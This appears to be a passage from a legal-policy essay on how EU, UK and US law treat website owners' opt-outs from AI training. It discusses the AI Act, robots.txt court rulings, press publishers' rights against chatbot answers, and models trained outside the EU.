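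The European Commission opened a consultation on opt-out protocols on December 1, 2025. According to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*, it planned to hold workshops with rightholders and AI companies, then publish a list of protocols and review it at least every two years. Lawenda reports that no list had appeared by October 2026. On October 19, in *Key Issues* (2026), a response to another Commission consultation, Creative Commons still complained that there was "no agreed standard" and asked for one, along with an EU register of opt-outs.

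Because of the delay, the Commission gained the power to punish companies for ignoring reservations before it had said which reservations they must look for. Giuseppe Abbamonte, the Commission's head of media policy, called the lack of a recognized protocol "the primary hurdle" to making the opt-out work, according to LexisNexis. Project DisCo defends the vague wording of Article 4, arguing that legislators deliberately avoided picking a technology so that experts and markets could develop one. That choice was reasonable in 2019 but is harder to defend seven years later, when a shop can opt out in a form that the companies don't read.

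Creative Commons went further and complained that existing tools such as robots.txt were not being respected. That overstates the problem for the large companies' training crawlers, most of which obeyed robots.txt when researchers tested them.

The Act also requires providers to publish a summary of the content they trained on. Cornelißen reports that Szpunar pointed to this summary when asked how rightholders could tell whether a company had respected their refusal. Under the Commission's template, large providers are asked to name only the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. A newspaper might appear on that list, but an illustrator with 40 drawings almost certainly would not. The list also doesn't show whether the company copied a domain's pages before or after the owner objected.

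### Answers that quote the news

*Like Company* mainly concerns chatbots that fetch an article and build an answer from it, a use the shared training signal doesn't cover. Like Company relied on the right that EU law gives press publishers over online uses of their publications. Szpunar thought a chatbot could infringe this right by reaching an article unlawfully, for instance by getting around a paywall or a block on scraping, or by repeating its wording so recognizably that a reader no longer needs the original. Anyone may still use the facts in an article.

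Like Company's own example would probably fail this test, because Gemini's answer invented details, which makes it a poor summary but doesn't copy the publisher's expression. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), the article described a singer's wish to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. When asked to summarize it, Gemini added a pool 25 meters long and critics worried about the dolphins' welfare, neither of which was in the article.

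Szpunar rejected Google's argument that publishers who put articles online for free implicitly consent to this use. A publisher therefore doesn't lose its rights over chatbot answers by failing to object. Only press publishers have this right, though, so the owner of example.com would have to rely on ordinary copyright in the recipes.

### Britain drops one plan and works on another

UK law has no equivalent of Article 4. Its text and data mining exception covers only non-commercial research, so in principle a company that trains a commercial model in the UK needs permission, which is the rule Newton-Rex wants. In December 2024 the government proposed replacing this rule with an EU-style exception and an opt-out. Musicians, authors and publishers campaigned against the plan, and in March 2026 the government reported that it no longer preferred this option but did not choose another.

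In October 2025 the CMA gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the CMA set rules for how Google runs its search business. In January 2026 it proposed requiring Google to let publishers keep their pages out of AI Overviews and similar features. Google introduced its Search Console control in June.

As in the Privacy Sandbox case, the CMA got further than any privacy regulator because it had a dominant company to bargain with. The CMA's demands led Google to give website owners in every country a control that it could have limited to Britain, but the default did not change.

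### What robots.txt is worth in American courts

The United States has no statute that gives an opt-out signal legal force, so publishers have turned to other laws. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET and PCMag, argued that OpenAI broke this law by crawling pages that its robots.txt disallowed. In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, of the federal court in Manhattan, dismissed the claim, comparing the file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass. The ruling is consistent with RFC 9309, which states that robots.txt rules are not a form of access authorization. Stein's ruling did not decide whether training on the pages infringed copyright.

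An older case, *Healthcare Advocates v. Harding* (2007), came out differently. A federal court in Pennsylvania accepted that robots.txt could be such a measure where the Internet Archive, a library of old web pages, used the file to decide which pages to withhold from the public. Robots.txt had legal force there because the Archive's software enforced it against users, much as Chrome enforced the FLoC header against advertisers' scripts. No such software enforces the file when GPTBot visits a news site.

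American courts have also disagreed about whether not opting out counts as permission. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a court in Nevada held that an author had licensed Google to show stored copies of his web pages because he knew how to prevent it and chose not to. In a 2013 case brought by the Associated Press against Meltwater, a news monitoring service, a court in New York refused to treat the absence of a robots.txt rule as permission. Both rulings depended on what the owners knew and how the copies were used, so neither settles whether not opting out permits AI training.

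### Models trained somewhere else

A country's copyright law applies to copying done there. If a company copies a German newspaper onto servers in Virginia and trains there, American law governs the copying, and Article 4(3) doesn't obviously apply. The company can then sell the finished model in Berlin. The maker of a browser feature like FLoC doesn't have this option, because the feature has to run where the user is.

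UK law requires permission for AI training, but this did not help Getty Images' photographers. Getty sued Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion, in London, but dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in the UK. Getty also argued that the model itself was an unlawful copy that Stability had brought into the country. In November 2025 the High Court rejected this argument because it found that the model did not store Getty's pictures, but it allowed Getty to appeal.

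A week later, the Munich Regional Court reached a different result in a case against OpenAI. It found that the model contained copies of song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce almost word for word, and that the mining exception did not cover those copies. On that view, a model trained abroad can still infringe in Germany. But the ruling helps only where a model has memorized a work, and passages from most web pages can't be extracted from a model.

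Under Recital 106 of the AI Act, a company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market should respect rights reservations wherever it did the copying. According to MLex, the aim is to stop companies from gaining an advantage by training under looser rules abroad.

But this sentence is in a recital, the introductory part of an EU law. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but don't have the same legal force, and *All AIs on the EU* (2025) points out that Article 53 doesn't mention training outside the EU. Supporters can argue that the EU often sets conditions for products made elsewhere, and that a duty to have a policy on reservations is one such condition. Opponents can argue that Article 53 requires compliance with EU copyright law, which a company copying pages in Virginia has not broken. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, asks whether a model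 trained in full compliance with another country's law can be released in the EU, and warns that the uncertainty could hamper the development and adoption of AI in Europe.

No court has settled this. Szpunar discussed training outside the EU, but in response to questions the judges were advised not to answer. The Commission could test its reading by fining a provider, which would surely challenge the fine. Providers have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply.

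In the meantime, the code has more practical effect than the recital. Its robots.txt commitment also covers crawlers outside Europe, and a company that has programmed its crawler to follow robots.txt has little reason to turn that off for American sites. European law may therefore protect a blog in Ohio, even though its owner has no rights under Article 4 unless somebody copies the blog in the EU.

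Legal doubt has kept some AI products out of Europe, as it did FLoC. In 2024 Meta withheld its image-reading Llama models from companies based in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, but this did not remove European websites from the models' training data. The same year, at the request of the Irish data protection authority, Meta postponed training on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. It went ahead in 2025 with a form for objecting. The training on posts is the closer match to FLoC, because privacy law applied and Meta could tell which users were in Europe.
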